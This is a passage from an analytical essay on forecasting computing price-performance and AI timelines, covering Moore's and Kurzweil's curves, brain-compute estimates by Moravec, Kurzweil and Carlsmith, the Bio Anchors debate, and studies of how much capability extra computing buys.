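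Their formula gives an error band for price-performance. Suppose price-performance has doubled every 18 months and the record contains 37 yearly changes, the same number as their series for transistor costs.

1. Twenty years hold 13.3 doublings, so the central forecast is a gain of about 10,000 times.
2. The drift is 0.693/1.5, or 0.46 a year in natural logarithms. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, with a typical size of 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift. That gives 0.37.
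3. The horizon term is 20 + 400/37, or 30.8. Carrying 63% of each shock forward raises it to 56.9.
4. The standard deviation is 0.37 times the square root of 56.9, or 2.8. Two standard deviations either way, which cover about 95% of outcomes, multiply or divide the central forecast by about 270.

The band therefore runs from a 38-fold gain to a 2.8 million-fold gain over the 20 years, which means an average doubling time between 3.8 years and 11 months. Transistor costs had shocks of 0.24, smaller than their speed of improvement would suggest. Using that figure narrows the band to between 280-fold and 390,000-fold, but its ends still differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

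About a third of the variance in this example comes from error in the measured drift. With only ten years of data, the total variance would be nearly twice as large, and most of it would come from that error.

The error band is probably still somewhat too narrow. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their full records, and someone forecasting at the time could not have known which ones these were. They also model drift as constant, though they note the evidence of faster-than-exponential growth over long spans and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

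Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units ever produced rather than to time, does not forecast much better than Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' forecasts and found that in the vast majority of cases they missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Tuomi against Kurzweil

Ilkka Tuomi questioned whether the record was exponential. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, he argued that people had extended a claim about the cheapest way to make chips to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond Moore's assumptions. Kling, in *The Pessimist*, quotes him as saying that strictly speaking there is no Moore's Law, and that its spread is an example of how modern societies manufacture myths.

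Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, then the quarter-MIPS computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, and the 1,000 MIPS computer he had recently bought for $2,000 had never existed. He thought Tuomi was claiming that progress in information technology was linear. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Tuomi hadn't claimed this. Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely to mean very fast growth.

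MIPS per dollar grew very fast between Kurzweil's two machines. If "several million" means $3 million and "recently" means 2003, it rose about six-million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 1.6 years on average. But any of the rising curves in the first table can be drawn through two points, so they can't show that the rate was constant.

The chip record supports Tuomi on that narrower question. Physics Today's *More on Moore's Law* reports that the doubling time lengthened from Moore's original one year to 18 months in the mid-1970s. Doubling every 18 months multiplies components about a hundredfold per decade, but Intel's processors went from about 29,000 transistors to 1.2 million between 1980 and 1990, a factor of only 41. By the 1990s the doubling time was close to two years.

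So the doubling time of components lengthened over the same century in which Nagy and colleagues found that the doubling times of their six measures shrank. Tuomi was right that a constant rate is a poor description. But his point doesn't support the expectation of slower growth in computing as a whole, because the long record shows growth faster than exponential.

### Stacked curves and the limits to hardware

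Kurzweil explains that computing can speed up even as each technology behind it slows, because new technologies replace old ones. Each follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and the pressure to find a replacement grows as it nears its limit. On Edge he counts five such technologies in twentieth-century computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Transistors took over when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still keep the vacuum. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) draws the same distinction between a single technology, which levels off, and a general capability such as computation, which tends to follow a pure exponential across a succession of S-curves.

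This has held so far, but a succession of S-curves doesn't by itself produce an exponential. Suppose each technology improves performance a thousandfold before it levels off. If a successor takes over every 15 years, performance across the whole series doubles about every 18 months. If the intervals shrink to 12 years and then nine, growth accelerates. If one successor arrives ten years late, performance stays roughly flat for a decade. The long-run curve therefore depends on when the successors arrive, which the forecaster has to assume.

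The ceiling of a logistic curve is also hard to detect in advance. At 1% of the ceiling, the doubling time is only 1% longer than at the start, and at 10% it is 11% longer, a difference that noise in the series would hide. Yet only a tenfold gain then remains, equal to about five years of growth at the original doubling time of 18 months.

Progress has already slowed in several parts of computing. Processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, when faster switching produced more heat than chips could shed. Manufacturers kept adding transistors by putting several processor cores on each chip. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry roadmap to project clock speed to 2016, and that actual growth fell substantially short. DRAM memory chips quadrupled in capacity every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, but doubled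 only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard-drive prices rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011, and were comparatively flat afterwards. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote in 2014, though they expected that chips might soon be unable to power all their transistors at once.

Energy sets a more distant limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If a chip performs 10^12 operations per joule and each operation erases 1,000 bits, it uses about 350,000 times the minimum energy, so its efficiency could double about 18.4 times before reaching the limit. *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for computations per kilowatt-hour, counting from 1975. At that rate, the chip would reach the limit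 in about 28 years. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle go further, but they would need more operations and more memory.

Rising factory costs may end the trend before physical limits do. Nagy and colleagues quote an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. Over 20 years that multiplies the cost by about a hundred, so the industry would need a far larger market to justify each new factory. Price-performance could also keep improving after energy per operation reaches its limit, since chips can become cheaper to make without becoming more energy-efficient.

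### A multi-logistic model of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 with a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research. In their fit, the third wave, based on deep learning, reaches its midpoint in mid-2024 and levels off between 2035 and 2040. A single logistic curve fitted to AI papers from 2008 to 2023 gave similar dates. They concluded from these results that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

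Neither series measures computing power or what AI systems can do. Each system adds one to the count whether it plays checkers or writes software, so the count could level off while each new system improved faster than the last.

Their data also can't rule out runaway growth. Jin and colleagues compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, another score that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. For all systems together, the three logistic curves scored 168.55. A log-periodic power law, which accelerates in waves toward a critical date and is best known from studies of financial bubbles, scored 168.88. The difference of 0.33 is negligible, even though the logistic curves level off and the power law belongs to the same family as the hyperbola. The logistic model scored clearly better for academic systems, by about 70 points, and was about five points better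 for industry systems.

The plateau lies outside the data. The fitted third wave has a ceiling of about 1,665 systems, and in 2023, the last year of the record, the curve stood at 42% of that. Data from before a logistic curve's midpoint only weakly constrain its ceiling. Jin and colleagues decisively rejected a single exponential but did not try a piecewise or double exponential. Whether growth levels off also depends on their assumption that no fundamental innovation will start a fourth wave, though they expect new breakthroughs in the long run.

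For hardware, the paper fits a logistic curve to the average number of transistors in new graphics processors (GPUs) from 1982 to 2022. The curve approaches saturation after 2035, but the same weakness applies to that ceiling.

### Why recent doubling times disagree

Estimates of how fast computing gets cheaper range from under a year to nearly five. The table converts several of them to doubling times.

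| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per constant dollar (Nordhaus) | From 1995 | 1.2 years |
| MIPS per dollar (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Up to 2008 | 1.7 years |
| FLOP/s per dollar (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Up to 2008 | 2.3 years |
| Lowest price of 32-bit peak FLOP/s (AI Impacts) | About 2011–2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 years |
| Typical recent estimates of price-performance | Early 2020s | 2 to 3 years |
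| Slope of a double exponential drawn through Kurzweil's chart | At 2023 | 0.93 years |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of quantity, as with Sandberg and Bostrom's two rates, and from AI Impacts' use of a 32-bit series. The length of the record also matters, because a drift measured over six years is far less certain than one measured over forty.

The last row gives the slope at the end of a fitted curve, while the others give rates observed between recent machines. Those who prefer the fitted slope argue that estimates of two to three years cover only the age of the GPU. They say a single technology slows as it matures, so a short window will show the slow part of an S-curve and miss the acceleration that new technologies have brought since 1900. They extend Kurzweil's chart with a 2023 graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, which delivers 21.4 trillion FLOP/s for $270 and falls close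 to the old trend. They add that price-performance can rise through cheaper manufacturing even if chips improve slowly.

The argument is a fair warning against extending a short trend for decades, but it is weakest for the period that AI Impacts measured. Doubling every year would have multiplied price-performance 64-fold between 2011 and 2017, while the AI Impacts rate gives a two- to fourfold gain. A new technology may make up the shortfall, as transistors once did, but that again assumes when a successor will arrive.

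From 2023 to 2030, the slower estimates imply a gain of about ten times, while proponents of the double exponential speak of a gain closer to a thousand times. But a thousandfold gain in seven years needs a doubling every 8.4 months, well below the 11 months their own curve gives for 2023. At a steady 11 months the gain is about 200 times, and the doubling time shrinks too little over seven years to add much to that.

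## Turning the curve into a date, and checking the dates

A fitted curve gives a level of computing for each future year. To turn it into a date, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, and most have chosen an estimate of the human brain's computing rate. Published estimates of that rate range from about 10^12 to 10^21 operations per second. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, computers would take 45 years to cross that range, so the choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of curve.

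### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec built his best-known estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do similar work. Moravec reasoned in four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections per second.
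2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. Multiplying the two figures gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Most of the uncertainty lies in the third step. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At a full centimetre square, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be only 30,000 times as large. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume changes the answer more. He estimates that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would lower the threshold to 10^12.

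In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled by neuron count and arrived at 10^13 operations per second. He later explained that he switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The two methods also attribute different shares of the brain's computing to each region. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's latest book, notes that the cerebellum holds three quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume.

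Moravec checked his result against chess. A general-purpose computer would need 3 million MIPS to match the speed of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody has measured that efficiency. If it was 1 in 3,000, the same match would support a threshold of 10^16 operations per second.

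He also estimated the brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Forecasts that track only speed leave out this requirement.

### Counting connections

Kurzweil used two higher thresholds in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He put functional simulation, in which a program does what each brain region does without copying its cells, at 10^16 calculations per second. For a simulation that captures the important behaviour of every neuron and every connection, he multiplied four numbers:

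10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 calculations per second

The last factor depends on how much detail a simulation needs. If one calculation per transaction were enough, the product would fall to 10^16.

The fullest study of the question came fifteen years later. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and compared four methods:

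- The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. For instance, 10^13 to 10^15 signals arriving at synapses each second, at 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, give 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method applies Landauer's principle to the brain's energy use. On about 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP's worth of work erases at least one bit, this is also a ceiling on FLOP/s.
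- The communication method infers computing from how much information the brain moves between its parts. Carlsmith described it only briefly and did not vet the estimates.

He found the mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and gave less weight to the functional method, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and saw a chance of under 10% that the task requires more than 10^21. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had estimated the requirement at about 10^21 and thought it could not be reached this century.

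Carlsmith worded his claims more carefully than the earlier forecasters did. He asked how much computing would be enough, given the right software, and said that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. A machine might therefore match people with far less computing. He also assumed that memory and communication would keep up, which they may not. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, could not store its 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

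### Kurzweil's dated formula

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century record. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his formula is:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 2023, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The year is 123 years after 1900, so the inner exponent is 1.23.
2. The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and 3.4^1.23 is 4.505.
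3. Multiplying by 6.00 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11.00 leaves 16.03.
4. S is therefore 10^16.03, or about 1.07 × 10^16.

This is just over his threshold for functional simulation, so he dated the $1,000 brain to around 2023. He expected the same power to cost one cent around 2037, which means $1,000 would have to buy 100,000 times as much by then, or 10^21 calculations per second. For the whole human race, he multiplied 10^16 by ten billion people to get 10^26, which the formula reaches for $1,000 around 2049.

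The curve is steep by the time it reaches these levels. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. As long as the doubling time keeps shrinking, a large error in the threshold, which is Kurzweil's brain estimate, moves the date only a little. Raising the threshold a thousandfold, from 10^16 to 10^19, delays the $1,000 brain from 2023 to about 2031. At a constant doubling time of 2.5 years, the same change would delay it by 25 years.

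### What $1,000 bought in 2023

The shortfall didn't keep shrinking. Kurzweil has since put a 2023 Google machine at about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. The formula's figure is about 80 times higher. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares the 2005 forecast with Kurzweil's own later data and likewise finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude.

Inflation explains little of this gap. The price-performance chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book uses constant 2023 dollars, but his formula has no stated base year. US consumer prices rose by about 56% between 2005 and 2023, so if the formula is in 2005 dollars, adjusting for inflation shrinks the gap from 80-fold to about 50-fold.

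In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation, and concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". But his formula predicted a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, or a doubling every 12 months on average. An 11,200-fold gain over those 18 years means a doubling every 16 months, which is also the rate he now quotes. The slower growth accounts for a factor of 20 in the shortfall. The remaining factor of four was already there in 2005, when the formula gave a higher value than his later data show for that year.

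The new chart also has a different shape. Kurzweil describes its trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. The reviewer in *Will our children become cyborgs?* measured 52 doublings in 80 years, or one every 18.4 months. He had relied on such a trend himself around 1980, when he proposed in an essay for graduate school to wait ten years before simulating the movement of the Earth's plates, because a machine 100 times as fast would by then be affordable. But Kurzweil's chart is flat from 1978 to 1988, and the trend took another five or six years to catch up.

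Even the 130 billion figure may overstate the hardware's performance for its price. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the last machine in Kurzweil's data is Google's TPU v5e, a chip designed for AI. Customers could only lease Google's chips at the time, so someone had to estimate a purchase price from a rental charge or an internal cost. Epoch AI, a research institute, avoids relying on one machine by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. It multiplies operations by their length in bits, so dividing its figures by eight gives the number of 8-bit operations. On that basis, $1,000 bought 7 × 10^13 operations per second in early 2023 and 1.75 × 10^14 by the end of 2025. Kurzweil's formula gives results about 150 times too high for the first date and 630 times too high for the second.

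The gap widened because Epoch AI's figures doubled every 1.7 years. AI Impacts found a slower rate up to early 2017, a doubling every 3.7 years, which would have produced only a 29-fold gain over 18 years.

Applying the formula to the measured level helps show how much the date depends on the threshold. The last two columns of the table start from 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023.

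| Threshold for $1,000 | Basis | Kurzweil's 2005 formula | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec's retina scaling | 2017 | By 2023 | By 2023 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not enough" | 2020 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil's functional simulation | 2023 | 2031 | 2039 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 2026 | 2036 | 2047 |
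| 10^19 | Kurzweil's neuron-level detail | 2031 | 2045 | 2064 |

On the formula, all five thresholds fall within 14 years. On the slowest trend they stretch over more than 40.

Kurzweil has also lowered the threshold. According to the same review, his 2024 book puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second, a hundredth of his 2005 figure. With the new figure, $1,000 did buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023, as he had predicted, because the hundredfold reduction more than offset the hardware's 80-fold shortfall from the curve.

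### Moravec and the computer engineers

Moravec's hardware dates have proved more accurate. In the mid-1970s he thought engineers could reach 10^12 operations per second in about ten years by linking a million one-chip computers, given a few billion dollars and an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Nobody tried this, and his later forecasts relied on machines that people would build anyway.

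C. Gordon Bell, a former head of research and development at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and Jim Gray, a database researcher, made another set of forecasts at Microsoft. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) took the technologist Peter Cochrane's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain and expected computers to match it by 2047, perhaps in a form people could wear. They also forecast a machine of 10^14 operations per second for about 2030. This matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, but they chose it because it was the speed needed to render the film *Toy Story* in real time. Each frame had taken seven hours to compute on a 165 MIPS machine, so showing 24 frames a second required a machine 605,000 times as fast.

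| Forecast | Level | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 in a supercomputer | Late 1990s | A few times 10^12 in 1998 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | About 10^14 for $10,000 in 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | More than 10^14 in a supercomputer | About 2008 | 2.8 × 10^14 in November 2006 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | About 1.3 × 10^14 in 2023 |
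| Bell and Gray, 1997 | 1.5 × 10^10 in a standard computer | 2010 | A four-core, 3 GHz processor needed only 1.25 instructions per cycle |
| Bell and Gray, 1997 | 10^14 in one computer | About 2030 | Reached by one graphics card by 2020 |
| Bell and Gray, 1997 | 10^15, possibly worn on the body | By 2047 | Reached by one $30,000 chip by 2023, but not in wearable form |

The 2020 figures refer to Nvidia's V100, which Carlsmith lists at about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000. Kurzweil's formula for 2020 gives 1.1 × 10^15 operations per second for $1,000, about 110 times what the V100 offered per dollar.

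Bell and Gray's 2030 date was later than their own growth rate implied. They put hardware progress at 60% a year, and at that rate a 605,000-fold gain takes 28 years, which gives 2022 when counted from the 1994 machines that rendered *Toy Story*. In 1975, Bell had correctly forecast that a million-dollar shared computer would cost $8,000 by 1997.

These successes depend on counting an AI chip's operations as equal to the general instructions Moravec had in mind. His own assessment of Deep Blue is a reason for caution, since he judged that its special chips matched 3 million MIPS at chess but that it was a 1,000 MIPS machine for any other purpose. Graphics chips are much more flexible than Deep Blue's chips, and the RX 7600 card comes close to Moravec's target even in 32-bit arithmetic, with 7.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000.

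Memory is further behind. The same card has 8 gigabytes, so $1,000 worth of these cards holds about 30 gigabytes, less than 1/3,000 of the 100 terabytes Moravec thought a brain needs. A computer that meets his full specification therefore still costs more than $1,000. He assumed memory would grow in step with speed, at about one megabyte per MIPS, as it had throughout the history of computing.

### What the machines could do

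A hardware forecast can come true without the capability it was meant to predict. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers had passed the threshold of 10^13 operations per second that *Mind Children* set. In 2004 Moravec was working on robots with computers that ran at about 10^9, which he compared to the brain of a guppy. Supercomputers had passed 10^14 by 2006, but no machine had anything like general human intelligence.

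Moravec had predicted that big machines would make no difference. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought researchers would have to wait for cheap hardware, so the fair test of his view is the $1,000 machine. In speed at least, machines at that price met his requirement at about the time AI systems began writing essays and passing bar exams.

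Developers trained those systems on thousands of expensive chips, so the speed of a $1,000 machine did not determine when they appeared, even though the timing looks impressive. In 2023, $1,000 worth of chips could run a small language model that writes coherent paragraphs. A supercomputer of 2006 was roughly as fast, but nobody then had a program that could do this on any machine. In between, researchers found better designs and trained the models on much larger computers.

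Moravec did have evidence that capability follows hardware at lower levels of computing power. When widely available computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, programs could read most printed text using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. But his examples ended at about 10,000 MIPS, and the threshold was 10,000 times higher, at 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second). He allowed time for this gap, predicting in *Rise of the Robots* that machines of that speed would start to rival human intelligence in 2050, two decades or more after his date for affordable hardware.

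Kurzweil also separated the two dates. Dettmers (2015) summarises his schedule as brain-like computing power by 2020 and strong AI, meaning human-like intelligence or better, by 2030. The delay exists because programmers can develop the software only once fast machines are available. Dettmers thought deep learning supported this, since good ideas from the 1990s were too slow to try until graphics chips sped them up. This explains why software would arrive after hardware, but not why the delay would be ten years rather than three or forty.

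Bell and Gray had noticed that their hardware forecasts were usually too cautious and Bell's software forecasts too hopeful. In 1960, after a year of research on speech recognition, Bell guessed that useful progress would take 20 years, and it took nearly twice as long. He also had bets with the speech researcher Raj Reddy about 2003. One was on whether a production car would be able to drive itself by then, and no such car was on sale that year.

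### From running a brain to training one

All the thresholds so far concern the speed needed to run a finished mind. Producing one through machine learning also requires training, which uses far more computing. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Moravec anticipated this in 1998, when he imagined factory supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, training programs that the robots would then copy.

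Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, based her 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, on how much compute it would take to train an AI to match people and when developers would be able to afford it. A person aged 30 has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s has done about 10^24 FLOP by that age. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If machines learned as efficiently as people do, GPT-3's training compute would have been within a factor of ten of the amount needed to match a person.

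Cotra expected machines to learn much less efficiently than people, so most of her estimates of training compute were far higher. She weighted several anchors, including all the computing done by animal brains over evolution. Other anchors started from a network about as powerful as the brain and varied its planning horizon, the span of time over which it has to learn the consequences of its actions. Training compute in these anchors rises in proportion to the horizon, so going from one second to one year multiplies it by about 30 million.

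*Biological Anchors*, an essay on the debate that followed, gives her result as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It consists mostly of invented dialogues, the first with a Moravec of 1988 who predicts strong AI around 2010. Yudkowsky agrees that such AI will come eventually, because brains show that the problem can be solved. But he argues that its date depends on how many operations some future design will need, which nobody can know before they have the design. The number of operations in a brain doesn't settle this, because engineers search for designs differently from evolution and may find one that works quite differently from a brain. He also pointed out that Cotra's version required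 about ten trillion times the computing of the single brain on which earlier forecasters had relied.

Cotra's defenders replied that the anchors set a rough upper limit on how long AI will take, without assuming that it will work like a brain. If known training methods would succeed with enough compute, AI should arrive by the time that much compute is affordable, and better methods would only bring it forward. This is a good answer to the charge that biology is irrelevant, but it makes the forecast less informative. It also doesn't fit how Cotra presented 2052, which was as a median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The reply also assumes that known methods would succeed at some affordable scale, and the brain's example cannot establish that.

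Yudkowsky suspected that biological estimates always put AI about 30 years away. In an exchange that *Bio Anchors* retells, Open Philanthropy's side answered that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years, so the date does not keep getting later. Yudkowsky replied that someone would publish another 30-year estimate two years before AI arrives.

By 2026 the evidence supported parts of both positions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from that year, finds that progress had come largely from more compute, as Cotra assumed. It also finds that the shift to a completely new kind of AI, which Yudkowsky thought likely to upset such calculations, had not occurred. But Cotra's median date looked about twenty years too late. She had projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms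 improved faster than she had assumed.

The difference matters because the anchors lay about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Closing that gap takes 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than the slower rate implies because she did not expect growth to stay so fast. By comparison, moving the planning horizon from a second to a year adds about 13 years at the slower rate and seven at the faster. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that this elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and cited Cotra's forecast for algorithms as one to distrust. Cotra said she had researched that forecast least.

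When the analyst John Crox put the observed growth rates into a later version of the model, the forecast date was 2030. The retrospective presents this as encouraging, since many people in the field now expect AI at around that time. But agreement with current opinion is a weak test, because both could be wrong. So far there is evidence about how fast compute grows, but very little about how much of it AI requires.

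### Where 2029 and 2045 stand

Kurzweil has not changed his dates. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text tries to tell the machine from a person, and he repeated the prediction in 2005 and 2024. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they wrote themselves. In September 2026 he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The first date now falls within the usual range of opinion, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

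Kurzweil based the 2045 date on a calculation about hardware and spending. In his 2005 account, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars of spending a year would then add 10^35 calculations per second of capacity each year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. *Halfway to the Singularity* observes that he didn't explain why he chose a billion rather than a million or a trillion.

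Kurzweil's own formula reaches 10^26 calculations per second in 2049, and its value for 2045 is 40 times lower. The book is also inconsistent about an earlier date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from a passage in which $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, but the formula reaches that level around 2026.

Starting from measured hardware gives a much later date. From 1.3 × 10^14 in 2023, doubling every 16 months, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second in about 2076. Lowering the brain estimate to 10^14 lowers the target to 10^24 and brings the date forward only to 2067. Kurzweil now describes 2045 mainly as the time when people will have extended their minds many millions of times over by connecting their brains to computers. That may or may not happen, but his original calculation no longer gives 2045.

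Kurzweil's 2029 prediction could still come true. That would be impressive for a prediction made in 1999, but it would not show that his method works. At the growth rate he quotes now, $1,000 will buy as much computing power as a human brain in 2031, using his 2005 threshold. Human-level AI in 2029 would therefore arrive two years before the affordable hardware that was supposed to come first and give programmers time to write the software.

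A single correct date is weak evidence. If ten forecasters each named a different decade of this century, one could be right by luck. Kurzweil's many other predictions give a better idea of his reliability. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong judged 172 claims he made in 1999 about 2009 and found 42% true and 46% false. Of 105 claims about 2019, they found 24% true and 67% false. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed.

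A forecaster who derives a date from a curve and a threshold should revise the date when either changes. Both have changed since 2005, but Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045.

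## How much capability additional computing buys

Forecasters who take a date from a hardware curve assume that machines with enough computing power will have matching abilities. If Vinge's half-joking 2005 rule holds, and software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware, that assumption is far too generous. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found something close to his rule in five fields with records of both computing power and results.

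### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so every tenfold increase in computing counts as a step of the same size.

| Field | Growth in computing per year | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 95% | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
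| Temperature, three days ahead | 51% | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 70% | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Elo is a rating system for players of games. A player with a 242-point lead can expect to score about 80% of the points.

Each tenfold increase produced about the same gain, so steady improvement required exponential growth in computing. In chess, this is because each extra move of foresight multiplies the number of positions to examine. If a player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means examining a million. In weather forecasting, a grid twice as fine in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. Between 1972 and 2017 the US weather agency, NOAA, cut the error in its three-day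 temperature forecasts from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase, that improvement takes about 300 million times the computing.

The percentages in the fourth column show how closely performance and computing rose together, but they don't separate the effect of computing from that of other improvements over the same years, above all better programs. Thompson and colleagues mention a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. Better programs must therefore account for a good part of the progress in chess, even though computing "explains" 88% of it. In addition, the measure of computing for chess is the number of positions a program examines per second, which depends on the program as well as the machine.

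They defend the causal reading by citing engineers' experiments. NOAA, for example, can let a forecast that has to finish in one hour run for two and check whether it improves. They also repeated the analysis using changes from one data point to the next, because two series can rise together without one causing the other. The result for Go held up well, at 209 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing. In chess the gain fell to 93 points, and changes in computing explained only 3% of the changes in rating. Among the weather forecasts, only the three-day one still showed a significant effect. This test is strict, since programmers may need years to exploit a new machine, but it makes the chess and weather results look less secure than they do in the table.

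The protein-folding result is the weakest. Of around 200 papers from a series of prediction contests, only five included enough information to work out the computing used, and one of those five figures is a rough multiple of another program's. A second analysis varied the computing but kept the method the same, using Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers. For the hardest proteins, the gain per tenfold increase in computing is about 0.3 points out of 100 in the analysis's table but 3% in its text. Both figures are well below the 6.7 from the main comparison, probably because the five systems compared there also differed in method.

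The oil result comes from one company, BP. Thompson and colleagues had meant to study four, but two had too little data and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0% and 100%. They also calculated BP's 43-point gain after removing a downward trend. With computing held fixed, BP's success rate fell by 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out.

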